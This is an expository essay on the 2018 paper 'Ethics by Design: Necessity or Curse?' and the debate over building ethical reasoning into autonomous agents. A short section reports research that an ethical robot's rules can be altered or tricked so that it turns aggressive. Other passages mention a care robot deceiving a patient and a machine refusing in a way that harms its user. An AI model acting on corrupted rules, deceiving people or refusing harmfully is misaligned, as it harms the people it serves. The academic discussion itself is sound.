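# "Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?" (2018): Whether and How to Build Ethical Reasoning into Autonomous Agents

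## The 2018 paper and the design options it compares

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a computer system could take right and wrong into account when it chooses what to do. The question became practical with autonomous agents, which are software systems and robots that choose their own actions without step-by-step human instruction. A medicine dispenser may have to choose between two patients when it can't supply both, and a care robot may have to weigh what a person wants against what is best for their health. People would call these choices moral if a nurse made them. Someone has to decide beforehand where the moral judgement in such choices will come from.

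In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) ask, "Can we, and should we, build ethically-aware agents?" They use "ethics by design" to mean both methods that let agents reason about the ethics of their decisions and methods that guarantee an agent's behaviour stays within given moral bounds. The seven-page paper has nineteen authors, led by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. It reports first conclusions from a thematic day in October 2017 at PRIMA 2017, a conference on multi-agent systems (systems in which many agents interact). They presented it the following February in New Orleans, at the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

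"Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?" opens with a joint discussion of responsibility, norms and the difference between human and machine decisions, then gives about a paragraph to each of nine speakers, whose subjects range from energy systems to robot tutors. It neither presents opposing sides on the question in its title nor answers that question. The conclusion proposes some next steps, such as finding industry partners and clarifying how machine ethics differs from the ethics of computing in general.

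### Regulation or design

Dignum and colleagues begin by dividing the responses to AI then under discussion into two types, regulation (through legislation and standards) and design. They address design, which they describe as ensuring that the systems themselves take ethical decisions at all times.

In "Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?", regulation places the burden on the people and institutions that define and monitor a system's behaviour. But the paper then describes two arrangements for a system that cannot reason ethically, a human supervisor and a controlled environment, and engineers have to build both. The contrast between regulation and design is therefore less clear than it looks. The paper's main distinction is between moral judgement outside the machine and moral judgement inside it. The options come from an earlier paper, Dignum's *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), which gives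 more detail on what each requires. Confusingly, that paper uses "regulation" as the name for the controlled environment.

### Who makes the moral judgement, and when

If a system cannot reason about ethics, a person can supervise it and step in, making the moral judgement while the system runs. This arrangement is known as a human in the loop. Dignum describes a range of such arrangements, from the autopilot, where the system is in control and a person supervises, to a "guardian angel" system that supervises what the person does. All of them depend on shared awareness, because the person has to know enough to decide at the moment of intervention. So even a system with no ethics of its own must, according to Dignum, work in real time, explain itself and show its internal state in a form the user can follow.

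Handing control to a human also raises a problem of timing. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014), which the 2018 paper cites for this option, divides the controller into three parts: an automatic controller, a human operator, and an advisory controller that switches between them. The advisory controller has to determine exactly when the human should take over, early enough for her to respond. The method generates such a controller automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating how a system must behave over time. So even with this option, the designers exercise some of the judgement in advance, because they have to specify which conditions call for a human.

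The alternative for a system without ethical reasoning is to control its surroundings so tightly that it cannot deviate. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a smart highway, where the road infrastructure is linked to each vehicle and controls it. The car never faces a moral decision, because the people who planned the road have removed the situations in which one would arise. The planners make the moral judgements before any car drives, and Dignum notes that this reasoning can therefore happen off-line, without time pressure. This approach requires a formal link from values to norms to behaviour, and institutions that monitor and control the result. It also requires an environment that can be controlled, which is much easier to achieve on a motorway than in a hospital ward.

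An artificial moral agent judges each case itself at run time, weighing moral considerations, and can explain its behaviour in moral terms. Designers can build one top-down, by programming explicit principles, for instance in a deontic logic (a formal logic of obligation and permission). They can also build one bottom-up, by letting it learn from data or feedback, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. Dignum and colleagues think a mixture may be necessary. Dennis and Fisher's *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), whose first author, Louise Dennis, also co-wrote the 2018 paper, describes one such mixture. The system learns some of the information an ethical theory requires, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and then applies the theory top-down. According to Dignum, all of these designs need the same formal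 link from values to behaviour as the controlled environment, plus rules for reasoning, training in morality and the ability to do it all in real time.

"Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?" holds that a machine can only select among categories or decisions that a human programmer supplied, either directly or through learning. The judgement is therefore not entirely the machine's own. People first use their judgement to pick the principles or the training examples, and the machine then applies that judgement to cases that nobody listed. Which principles they should pick is a separate problem.

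The options can also be combined. Dignum and colleagues expect a system to need explicit ethical reasoning only when it has had to go outside limits that people set in advance as ethical, or when it detects a conflict between ethical principles. An agent built this way would stay within the preset limits nearly all the time.

Dignum's 2017 list also included random choice, which the 2018 paper omits without comment. A system facing a moral dilemma could pick an option at random, on the reasoning that if choosing between two wrongs is ethically problematic, it can avoid making a deliberate choice. Dignum conceded that a random mechanism can be neither accountable nor responsible, which seems reason enough to leave it out.

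### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Those two words belong to a set of three principles that "Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?" proposes for making AI systems serve the good of society. Accountability means that a system has to explain and justify its decisions and actions to its users and to anyone else it deals with. Its decisions must therefore be traceable to its algorithms, which need some representation of the moral values and social norms that hold where the system operates. Responsibility covers both the role of the people around the system and the capability of the system itself, and anyone diagnosing an error has to consider both. As more parties contribute to a decision, designers need ways to link it to the data it used and to each party's actions. Transparency means that people can describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which the system makes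 decisions and learns, and can see who governs its data and how.

In Dignum's scheme, the design option determines who carries these burdens. Under human supervision, the user carries all three. In a controlled environment, the institutions are accountable and responsible, but the system must still be transparent. An artificial moral agent carries all three itself, with its accountability coming from explaining its decisions and its responsibility from deliberating about them.

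That last allocation is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, where Dignum and colleagues insist that accountability "must remain on the humans", whether they designed the machine, deployed it or use it. Accountability can mean giving an explanation or bearing blame or liability. A program may be able to explain itself, but it cannot bear blame or liability since, as Dignum and colleagues remark, nobody can fine a computer or put it in jail. Whoever chooses an artificial moral agent still needs an identifiable person or organisation to answer for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), in summarising Dignum's three principles, also describes her view of responsibility as centred on people, with developers and organisations that use AI taking responsibility for their systems.

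### Moor's four kinds of machine

The design options differ in how much ethics they put into the machine. They fit fairly well on James Moor's scale, a common yardstick in machine ethics, although the 2018 paper doesn't use it. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, explained the scale for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments.
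- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor puts Isaac Asimov's fictional robots here, because they consult their three laws before they act.
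- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Dennis and Fisher define a fully moral agent differently, as one that can decide its own criteria for right and wrong. Their definition does not include consciousness.

A supervised system with no ethical reasoning is an ethical impact agent, or an implicit ethical agent if its designers gave it alarms and safety reflexes. On the smart highway, the car alone is an impact agent, while the car and road together form an implicit one. The artificial moral agent is an explicit ethical agent, and none of the design options requires a full one. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents because full agents were too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and implicit agents too modest. Moor's scale is still used, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses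 its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

The distinction that matters for this choice, between implicit and explicit ethical agents, is not firm. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) allowed that in some cases the difference may be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) raised a stronger objection in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. They argue that Moor's test requires examining the machine's internal logic, which doesn't help a regulator when the machine is complex and opaque, and they propose a test that an outside observer can apply instead. Marija Slavkovik is also one of the nineteen people who wrote "Ethics by Design".

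In "Ethics by Design", an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it. For an agent to count as explicit, observers must have a theory of which actions are ethical that predicts the agent's behaviour, at least in part, better than any other known theory. They must also be unable to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions. A robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase is an implicit agent if the manufacturer can prove that it will never push the child down the stairs. It can count as explicit if no such proof is possible and the best available theory predicts that it will generally avoid pushing the child.

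The 2018 definition of ethics by design requires both ethical reasoning and guaranteed moral bounds, but by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' test, a complete guarantee turns an explicit agent into an implicit one. As an example of implicit agency, they give an ethical reasoning system that Slavkovik herself had developed with Dennis and Fisher. Dennis and Fisher discuss the same work, on an unmanned aircraft, among explicitly ethical systems. Both labels are defensible, because Dennis and Fisher classify a system by how the program decides, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues classify it by what its makers can guarantee. The second approach matters legally because a broken guarantee about an implicit agent is a product defect, which ordinary product liability rules can deal with.

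### Two meanings of "ethics by design"

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also describe implicit agents as machines that behave "ethically by design", which is close to the reverse of the 2018 paper's usage. The phrase was ambiguous at the thematic day too. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher at the Sorbonne, separated its two main meanings by asking two questions. The first was how designers can adopt a responsible method of development, so that their systems are transparent, explainable and in keeping with human values. The second was whether ethical reasoning can be embedded in the way an autonomous system makes the decisions people delegate to it. A team can achieve either without the other, because responsible design is a practice people can apply to any product, while ethical reasoning is a capability of the machine.

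Dignum and colleagues define their subject by the machine's capability, but several of the talks they report are about responsible design. Marlies van Steenbergen spoke about the ethics of the design process itself, including the responsible use of personal data. Slavkovik discussed online services that track users and narrow down what each one gets to read or buy. Users neither see nor approve the parameters behind the selection, and she asked whether this violates their autonomy and whether a strategic designer could use it to shape the behaviour of a whole group. Maurizio Caon discussed continuous health monitoring and asked whether a national health service could tax bad habits, or share the data with insurers who then adjust their prices. A machine that reasoned about ethics would not settle these questions, because the decisions belong to the companies and health services that run the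 systems.

Responsible design has since become the more official meaning of "ethics by design". At the same 2018 conference, d'Aquin and colleagues, in *Towards an "Ethics by Design" Methodology for AI Research Projects*, used the phrase for a way of running research projects, arguing that AI researchers lack the training to foresee ethical problems by themselves. The European Commission's guidance of November 2021, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, uses it in the same sense. Dainow and Brey (2021) wrote the guidance at the Commission's request, mainly for researchers funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Applicants don't have to follow it, and according to its disclaimer it "does not constitute official EU guidance".

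Dainow and Brey's stated aim is to make people think about ethical concerns while they develop a system. They start from six principles: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with oversight. They turn these into requirements, and the requirements into tasks for six phases of development, from setting objectives to testing. For example, a system that approves loans must be able to explain each decision in readable form, while one that manages appointments can explain less. If a machine could hurt someone and takes voice commands, its designers must include a spoken emergency stop, which is implicit ethics in Moor's terms.

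The guidance also limits what an artificial moral agent could do. Dainow and Brey require human oversight unless developers can give compelling reasons against it. They also rule out systems that decide fundamental personal, economic, social or political matters without oversight and a route to redress, however well those systems reason. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) keeps the Commission document's definition of ethics by design, which brings moral principles into the design, development and monitoring of a system. A company can meet that definition with a product that cannot reason about ethics.

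## Deciding whether ethical judgement belongs inside the machine

Building an artificial moral agent needs its own justification, beyond the arguments for responsible design. Dignum and colleagues offer some reasons in passing. Systems will end up in situations outside the limits people set for them. A human supervisor can judge whether to step in only if she gets enough information in time. And people are unlikely to trust a system that can't explain what it did.

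In the month that Dignum and colleagues presented their paper, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, rejected seven reasons that researchers commonly give for building moral machines. They asked for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, often disagreeing with each other. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended artificial moral agents for some uses but not others.

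### Situations nobody foresaw

One argument is that robots are becoming too complex, and their surroundings too varied, for engineers to list every situation in advance. Robots would therefore need some moral competence to govern actions that nobody planned. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can instead restrict where the machine operates. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not have known its next move, but this did no harm because it could only play Go.

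Formosa and Ryan reply that a driverless car has no equivalent of the Go board. Robbins later suggested creating one with zones that keep out pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, much like the smart highway. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous, and that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone.

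Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that safety features are the normal remedy for dangerous machines. A lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people, and nobody thinks the door needs morals. Formosa and Ryan agree about lifts, but they list cases where safety isn't enough. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't pull out someone who has fallen in. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. A robot built only for safety would try to make a patient take medicine he has refused.

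These cases show that somebody has to make a moral choice, but Formosa and Ryan's argument requires that the machine make it. In their main example, a car must hit either one person or several and has no time to consult a supervisor, but engineers could still settle the rule beforehand. Alejandro Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks they should, and that the car should do what the law demands with no moral reasoning of its own. He thinks even current healthcare robots can manage with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", because the programmers have already done the moral reasoning.

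The disagreement is then about how many different situations a machine will meet. The refused medicine seems a better case for reasoning at run time than the car crash, because the right response depends on the patient, the drug and the doctor's instructions, and a programmer would struggle to list all the combinations.

Some researchers say that moral machines are inevitable as robots move into hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a machine can work in a morally charged place without anyone giving it a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator how likely it is that the caller is having a heart attack. The operator decides what to do. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa replies that Corti only supports a human task, so it is a poor guide to tasks that people hand over completely.

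Supervision works with Corti because the operator is already on the call, has the relevant information and was going to make the decision anyway. A passenger in a driverless car has none of these advantages, and Ben Byford doubts that passengers would even stay alert.

The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins on inevitability. He also rejected complexity as a special reason to build moral machines, since the real world makes every robot somewhat unpredictable. But he thought a moratorium was premature, because in 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes.

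### Whether built-in ethics earns trust

Dignum and colleagues base much of their case on trust. They cite Michael Winikoff's argument that explanation is a key factor in whether people will trust autonomous systems, and a proposal by the engineering body IEEE for a "why-did-you-do-that" button on robots.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. Trust in the algorithm would require its makers to open it to scrutiny, trust in the designers would require a code of conduct, and trust in the development process would require standards and certificates. None of these measures requires a machine that reasons about ethics. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines because robots are unpredictable and then expect the public to trust them.

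Formosa and Ryan separate trust in a thing's reliability from trust in someone's reasons for acting. Built-in ethics might help people trust a machine's reasons but make them trust its reliability less. People know what an ordinary bomb will do, whereas a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. For moral reasons, a care robot might even deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

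Winfield wants every robot to be able to explain itself, whether or not it reasons about ethics. An elderly person should be able to ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, and come to trust it as it keeps behaving the way she expects. He doubts that her trust would depend much on the robot's ethics, and notes that nobody has run the field trials needed to find out. Trust is therefore a good reason to build robots that explain themselves but a weak reason to give them moral reasoning, unless the decisions they need to explain are themselves moral.

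Surveys suggest that people would also be reluctant to accept machines with built-in ethics. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies covering driving, parole, medicine and the military. In the first, participants rated how acceptable it was for a human driver, or for a computer program, to make life-and-death decisions in a car. On a five-point scale, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The aversion persisted in studies where participants were told that the decision had turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute it partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel.

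The researchers then tried to reduce people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. Presenting the machine as more capable of feeling did not help. Presenting it as more expert helped only when they made its advantage especially obvious. Limiting the machine to advice also helped, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that moral reasoning will persuade the public to let a machine decide.

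### A higher standard or a different one

Bigman and Gray asked whether machines should make moral decisions at all. How people judge a machine that has already made one is a separate question. Dignum and colleagues say people appear to hold such a machine to a higher standard than a human, and suggest this may be because it can't plead empathy, distraction or confusion as a person can.

"Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?" cites as evidence *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), in which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They compared judgements about a human and a robot facing the same dilemma, in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to divert the train, and blamed the robot more if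 it didn't. They generally thought the human was permitted to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

Malle and colleagues' participants seem to have applied a different standard to robots, under which a robot ought to intervene and a human may stand back. If the standard were simply higher, they would have judged the robot more harshly whatever it did. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the same reversal in three further studies, where participants blamed robots more for inaction than for action and did the opposite for humans. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar blame judgements in the United States and Japan.

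Chen and Xie (2026) complicate this in *The Alignment Target Problem*, a study in which 1,002 American adults each judged one of four versions of the mine-train dilemma.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
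| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The gap between the repairman and the plain robot was not statistically significant, but mentioning the engineers lowered approval. The share who thought the train should be diverted was 10 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the plain robot, and 13 points lower for the engineers. Both differences were significant. This matters for ethics by design because a maker who publishes a robot's moral rules draws attention to its programming. People may then object to a choice they would have accepted from a robot whose makers were not mentioned.

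Chen and Xie did not ask about blame, where a difference between humans and robots seems to remain. They cite thirteen later studies by Malle's group, which found that people apply similar norms to both but blame humans less for failing to act. This fits the suggestion about excuses fairly well, since people may forgive a person for freezing but not a machine.

When a robot has a duty to intervene, people judge its choice by the victims' innocence as well as their number. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall and colleagues ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total, using rescue dilemmas in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, participants favoured rescuing two over one.

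Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed humans and machines equally for violating norms. Taken together, the experiments support only the claim that people are less forgiving of a robot that fails to act in a sacrificial dilemma, not that they hold machines to a higher standard in general. A designer therefore can't satisfy the public just by making a machine more cautious.

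### What the machine would have to recognise

Dignum and colleagues question whether machines can make ethical judgements and whether society would accept them. People can often work out what is right from very few examples, whereas machines choose within categories that people have supplied. Society also presumes that people, but not machines, are moral agents until something shows otherwise, so it must demand proof or certification of a machine's moral reasoning. Nobody has clearly described what that proof would consist of, let alone agreed on it.

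The lack of an agreed standard also weakens the hope that machines will reason better than people because they never tire or play favourites. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that "better" presupposes a known standard of moral truth, and that emotions may be a necessary part of moral judgement. Rosas answers that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimal consensus. Formosa and Ryan say the comparison needs no theory of moral truth, since a driver in a sudden crash acts on instinct, while a car could have time to take moral considerations into account. Susan and Michael Anderson, who are developing an elder-care robot, would not let a machine act autonomously where there is no consensus on the right behaviour. Under that limit, a certifier could at least test the machine on cases where ethicists agree.

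If machines became better at moral decisions, people might lose the skill of making them. Adam Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories. Formosa and Ryan take it more seriously and advise caution in care work, where people exercise important moral skills.

Another of the seven reasons is that a moral machine could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with the example of a car with a breathalyser that won't start for a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan think the example supports giving machines moral reasoning, since a simple lock cannot take her situation into account. Poulsen, who supports artificial moral agents in care, would never turn a breathalyser into one, because it could face a situation where either choice causes harm.

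When an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, Erica Neely thinks the right response depends on what the robot is for. A care robot that the person accepted for the sake of their health should probably refuse, while one that only serves as a second pair of hands should fetch the wine.

The remaining reason for building moral machines is that doing so teaches people about morality. The Andersons say they used experts' judgements to derive a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that programming ethical theories reveals much about how people actually reason. Even if it does, that justifies building such machines in a laboratory but not buying them for hospitals.

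At the 2017 thematic day, Gonzalo Génova raised a more basic objection. He argued that programmers have been teaching machines ethics for decades, because every choice a machine makes follows principles somebody built in. A machine that learns from labelled examples still ends up following a code of conduct. Both methods leave out recognising what has value, and above all recognising a human being as worthy of respect.

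*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and picks the least unethical action. The agent relies on something outside itself to identify which actions would violate which principle, so it could apply its principles perfectly and still injure someone whom its sensors had failed to register as a person.

It is less clear whether a machine has to respect people or only treat them as respect requires. Fossa imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a care robot that keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot wrongs her, but a rule about refusals would prevent this without giving the robot any attitude towards her. Génova's objection is most serious in cases where nobody thought to write such a rule.

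Matthijs Smakman, who studies robot tutors, wondered whether robots need moral concepts at all. People use concepts such as obligation and fairness partly to motivate each other to promote well-being. A robot programmed to be completely rational would not need that motivation, so a concept of well-being might be enough. But fairness also helps settle whose well-being comes first, which a triage robot has to decide. Chen and Xie cite a study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people wanted AI agents to put fairness before total welfare when resources were scarce more often than they wanted humans to. The patient who refuses medicine is also a difficult case for Smakman, unless well-being already includes making one's own decisions. Even a robot that used only a concept of well-being would still be reasoning about ethics, but with fewer concepts.

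### Who answers for the decision

Dignum and colleagues write that under ethics by design "the AI system is the ethical agent itself", yet they insist that accountability stays with humans. The two statements are compatible if an ethical agent is only a component that carries out moral deliberation, though the term then overstates the component's role. The Andersons see ethical machines this way. Their machines make and act on ethical decisions but lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible, and the Andersons want the designers and builders to take the blame for any misconduct. Charisi and colleagues similarly say that the motivation for a machine to behave ethically lies with its designers, its users and the regulators.

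A remaining question is who is liable when something goes wrong. Dignum and colleagues want a way to transfer responsibility from the machine to "some other socially significant entity". They say governments should specify the ethical framework, companies should ensure that their systems comply, developers should find ways to make opaque systems respect important properties, and users must not misuse the systems. They don't say how a court should divide liability when several of these parties fail at once.

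Formosa and Ryan treat this as a practical problem that regulation can solve. A law could make manufacturers or owners fully liable for driverless cars, or require every user to pay a tax or insurance premium. They compare whoever is liable to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. Insurance pays the victims, though it may not satisfy people who want to see an individual punished.

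In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent, human or machine, reduced the blame participants gave the other. Describing a robot as having made a decision may therefore lead people to place less blame on the company that built it. A legal rule that names the liable party in advance would guard against this better than a statement of principle.

### How an ethical robot can be turned

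Building moral reasoning into a robot also gives attackers something new to corrupt, as Vanderelst and Winfield argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield summarises their finding that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. The change was so easy because a few lines held all of the robot's ethical rules. People can also trick such a robot into misbehaving without changing its code.

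Winfield concedes that attackers can hack any robot, but he considers moral machines unusually vulnerable because compromised ethical rules are so dangerous. This undercuts the idea that built-in ethics would prevent misuse, since the feature meant to block bad orders may be the easiest part to reverse.

Poulsen's approach to design, in which safety features always override moral reasoning, suggests a partial defence, although he proposed it for other reasons. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, to preserve her independence, but locks her out when she is about to hit something. If engineers kept the collision lock separate from the moral code, someone who corrupted the code would still have to defeat the lock.

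### When a system needs explicit ethical reasoning

Any computation uses resources and reflects somebody's priorities, so in a sense every decision a machine makes is ethical. Dignum and colleagues reserve the term for decisions that bear on human dignity and well-being. By their test, a machine needs to reason explicitly about such decisions when it has left its preset limits or faces a conflict of principles.

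The test gives sensible answers in easy cases. A lift does not meet it, because a lift never leaves its limits and has no principles to balance. A care robot meets the test when its patient refuses medicine, since protecting the patient's health then conflicts with respecting his autonomy.

Some of Formosa and Ryan's cases fit less well. When two patients need the same dose, the same principle supports treating each of them, so no two principles conflict. A robot that rolls past a drowning man may have stayed within every limit on its own behaviour. To cover these cases, a designer would have to count competing claims under one principle as a conflict, and include duties to help among the limits. The machine must also detect when it has crossed a limit or met a conflict, so some part of it has to keep track of the limits and principles all the time, even if it rarely deliberates.

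Meeting the test doesn't settle whether the machine should decide, because people disagree about some conflicts, and in those cases the Andersons would keep a human in the loop. The best candidates for built-in judgement are conflicts where informed people largely agree on the answer but nobody is available to give it in time. When a medicine dispenser can't supply both of two patients, choosing between them is a moral decision, but if the next dose is an hour away, the dispenser can call a nurse.

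## Choosing the norms an agent should follow

A designer who builds moral judgement into a machine still has to decide which rules it should apply. The planners of a smart highway likewise have to decide which rules the road should enforce. At the 2017 thematic day, Maite Lopez-Sanchez, a computer scientist at the University of Barcelona, presented a way to calculate which rules to choose from a list of candidates, based on a ranking of moral values.

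### Values, norms and change

A value, such as equality or respect, is a general standard for telling right from wrong. A norm, such as waiting your turn in a queue, governs behaviour in a specific situation. In Lopez-Sanchez's account, norms promote values. For example, a rule that people wear dark clothes at funerals promotes respect. The value alone does not determine what people should wear, and where mourners wear white, a different norm promotes the same value.

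Dignum and colleagues complain that AI researchers commonly introduce norms without much discussion, and that most work on norm-following agents assumes the norms are fixed. Technology is changing social norms, so designers need tools to identify the norms, revise them and adapt to new situations.

Dignum and colleagues divide the work into three stages: process (how people create the norms), product (what the resulting norms are like) and use (how designers apply them in a working system). At every stage they want traceability, support for change and measurability. If a care robot has a rule about refused medicine, for instance, the patient's family should be able to find out who set it and why, the hospital should be able to revise it, and there should be an objective way to assess how good the rule is and how well the robot applies it. They offer no measures of their own, so the scheme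 works as a checklist for methods like Lopez-Sanchez's.

### The border example

The details of the method are in an earlier paper. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, had human authorities in mind as well as software agents. Madrid's participation website, they note, was hosting more than two thousand proposals from citizens, too many to compare by hand. Their example is much smaller, with five candidate norms for an airport border:

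- n1: all passengers may cross freely.
- n2: all passengers must register their passports.
- n3: all passengers must fill in a form.
- n4: locals must fill in the form.
- n5: visitors must fill in the form.

Each norm gets a variable, x1 to x5, which is 1 if the authority adopts the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The authority then declares how the norms are related, and each relation becomes a constraint. Free crossing is incompatible with compulsory registration and with a compulsory form for everyone, so x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x3 ≤ 1. Registration and the form are substitutes, since either shows who is crossing, so x2 + x3 ≤ 1. The general form rule, n3, already covers locals and visitors, so the authority can't adopt it with n4 or n5. It also can't adopt n4 and n5 together, because they would amount to n3.

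A solver, a standard optimisation program, then looks for the permitted set with the highest score. Five norms have only 32 possible subsets, but the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

If every norm counts for one point, four permitted sets tie for the best score, with two norms each: {n1, n4}, {n1, n5}, {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}. Two of these sets open the border to everyone and two require everyone to register, so this scoring doesn't settle the main policy question.

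### Adding costs

To get a more useful answer, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues change what a norm is worth and give it a cost. Its worth is now its "generalisation power". A norm that no other norm covers gets 1, and norms under the same general norm share its power equally, so n1, n2 and n3 get 1 each while n4 and n5 get ½ each. Free crossing costs 0, registration costs 2 for machines and staff, the general form costs 5, and each narrower form rule costs 2. The budget is 5. With equal weight on worth and economy, the score is:

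score = 0.5 × (total power ÷ 3) + 0.5 × (1 − total cost ÷ 5)

The 3 is the combined power of n1, n2 and n3, and it keeps the first half of the score on the same scale as the second. The main candidates score as follows.

| Norms adopted | Worth | Economy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {n1} | 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 0.5 × (1 − 0/5) = 0.500 | 0.667 |
| {n1, n4} | 0.5 × 1.5/3 = 0.250 | 0.5 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.300 | 0.550 |
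| {n2} | 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 0.5 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.300 | 0.467 |
| {n4} | 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 0.083 | 0.5 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.300 | 0.383 |
| {n2, n4} | 0.5 × 1.5/3 = 0.250 | 0.5 × (1 − 4/5) = 0.100 | 0.350 |
| {n3} | 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 0.5 × (1 − 5/5) = 0 | 0.167 |

The highest-scoring set is {n1}. Adding the form for locals would raise worth by 0.083 but lower economy by 0.2. A special provision in the formula gives the empty set a score of 0. Without it, the empty set would score 0.5 because it costs nothing, and would beat every set that leaves out n1.

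Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues then raise the cost of n1 (free crossing) to 6, reasoning that leaving passports unchecked may cause political trouble with neighbouring countries. That exceeds the budget, so every set containing n1 is ruled out and {n2} wins with 0.467. A much smaller increase would have had the same effect, because n1 and n2 (registration) have the same power, so n2 wins as soon as n1 costs more than 2. The border policy therefore depends on whether the political trouble is estimated to cost more or less than some passport machines and a few staff.

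The budget is also the number that costs are divided by, so a bigger budget makes every cost count for less. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also try measuring a norm's worth by the number of norms it covers, including itself, which gives n3 a worth of 3. If n1 costs 6, the solver picks a single norm costing 2 when the budget is 5 and picks n3 when the budget is 10, although n3 also fits within the smaller budget.

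### Adding moral values, and a conflict nobody declared

The third part of the score covers moral values and has its own weight. The authority ranks the values, and each is worth one point more than all the values below it combined, so three values would be worth 4, 2 and 1. A norm earns the points of every value it supports, and a set earns the total for its norms. In the border example, n1 supports free movement and the other four norms support safety. If society prefers free movement, n1 earns 2 points and the others earn 1 each.

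When all the weight is on values, {n1} and {n2, n4} each score 2 points, and {n1, n4} and {n1, n5} tie for first with 3. Adding a norm always raises the score, because every candidate norm supports at least one value.

But {n1, n4} is a strange result, because it lets everyone cross freely yet makes locals fill in a form. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had declared free crossing incompatible with a form for everyone, but not with a form for locals, and the solver checks only declared conflicts. They call a set "sound" if it contains no conflicts or redundancies, but here that can only mean no declared ones. {n2, n4} has a similar flaw, because it makes locals both register their passports and fill in the form, although the example treats those requirements as interchangeable when they apply to everyone.

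Making each narrow norm inherit the conflicts of the general norm above it would solve this problem at the border but forbid too much elsewhere. For example, "nobody may enter the ward" conflicts with "nurses may enter the ward", but the narrower "visitors may not enter the ward" doesn't. A reliable check would have to compare whom each norm covers and what it requires of them. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues list the automatic discovery of relationships between norms as future work. Two thousand proposals make about two million pairs, so I doubt people could realistically declare all the relationships by hand.

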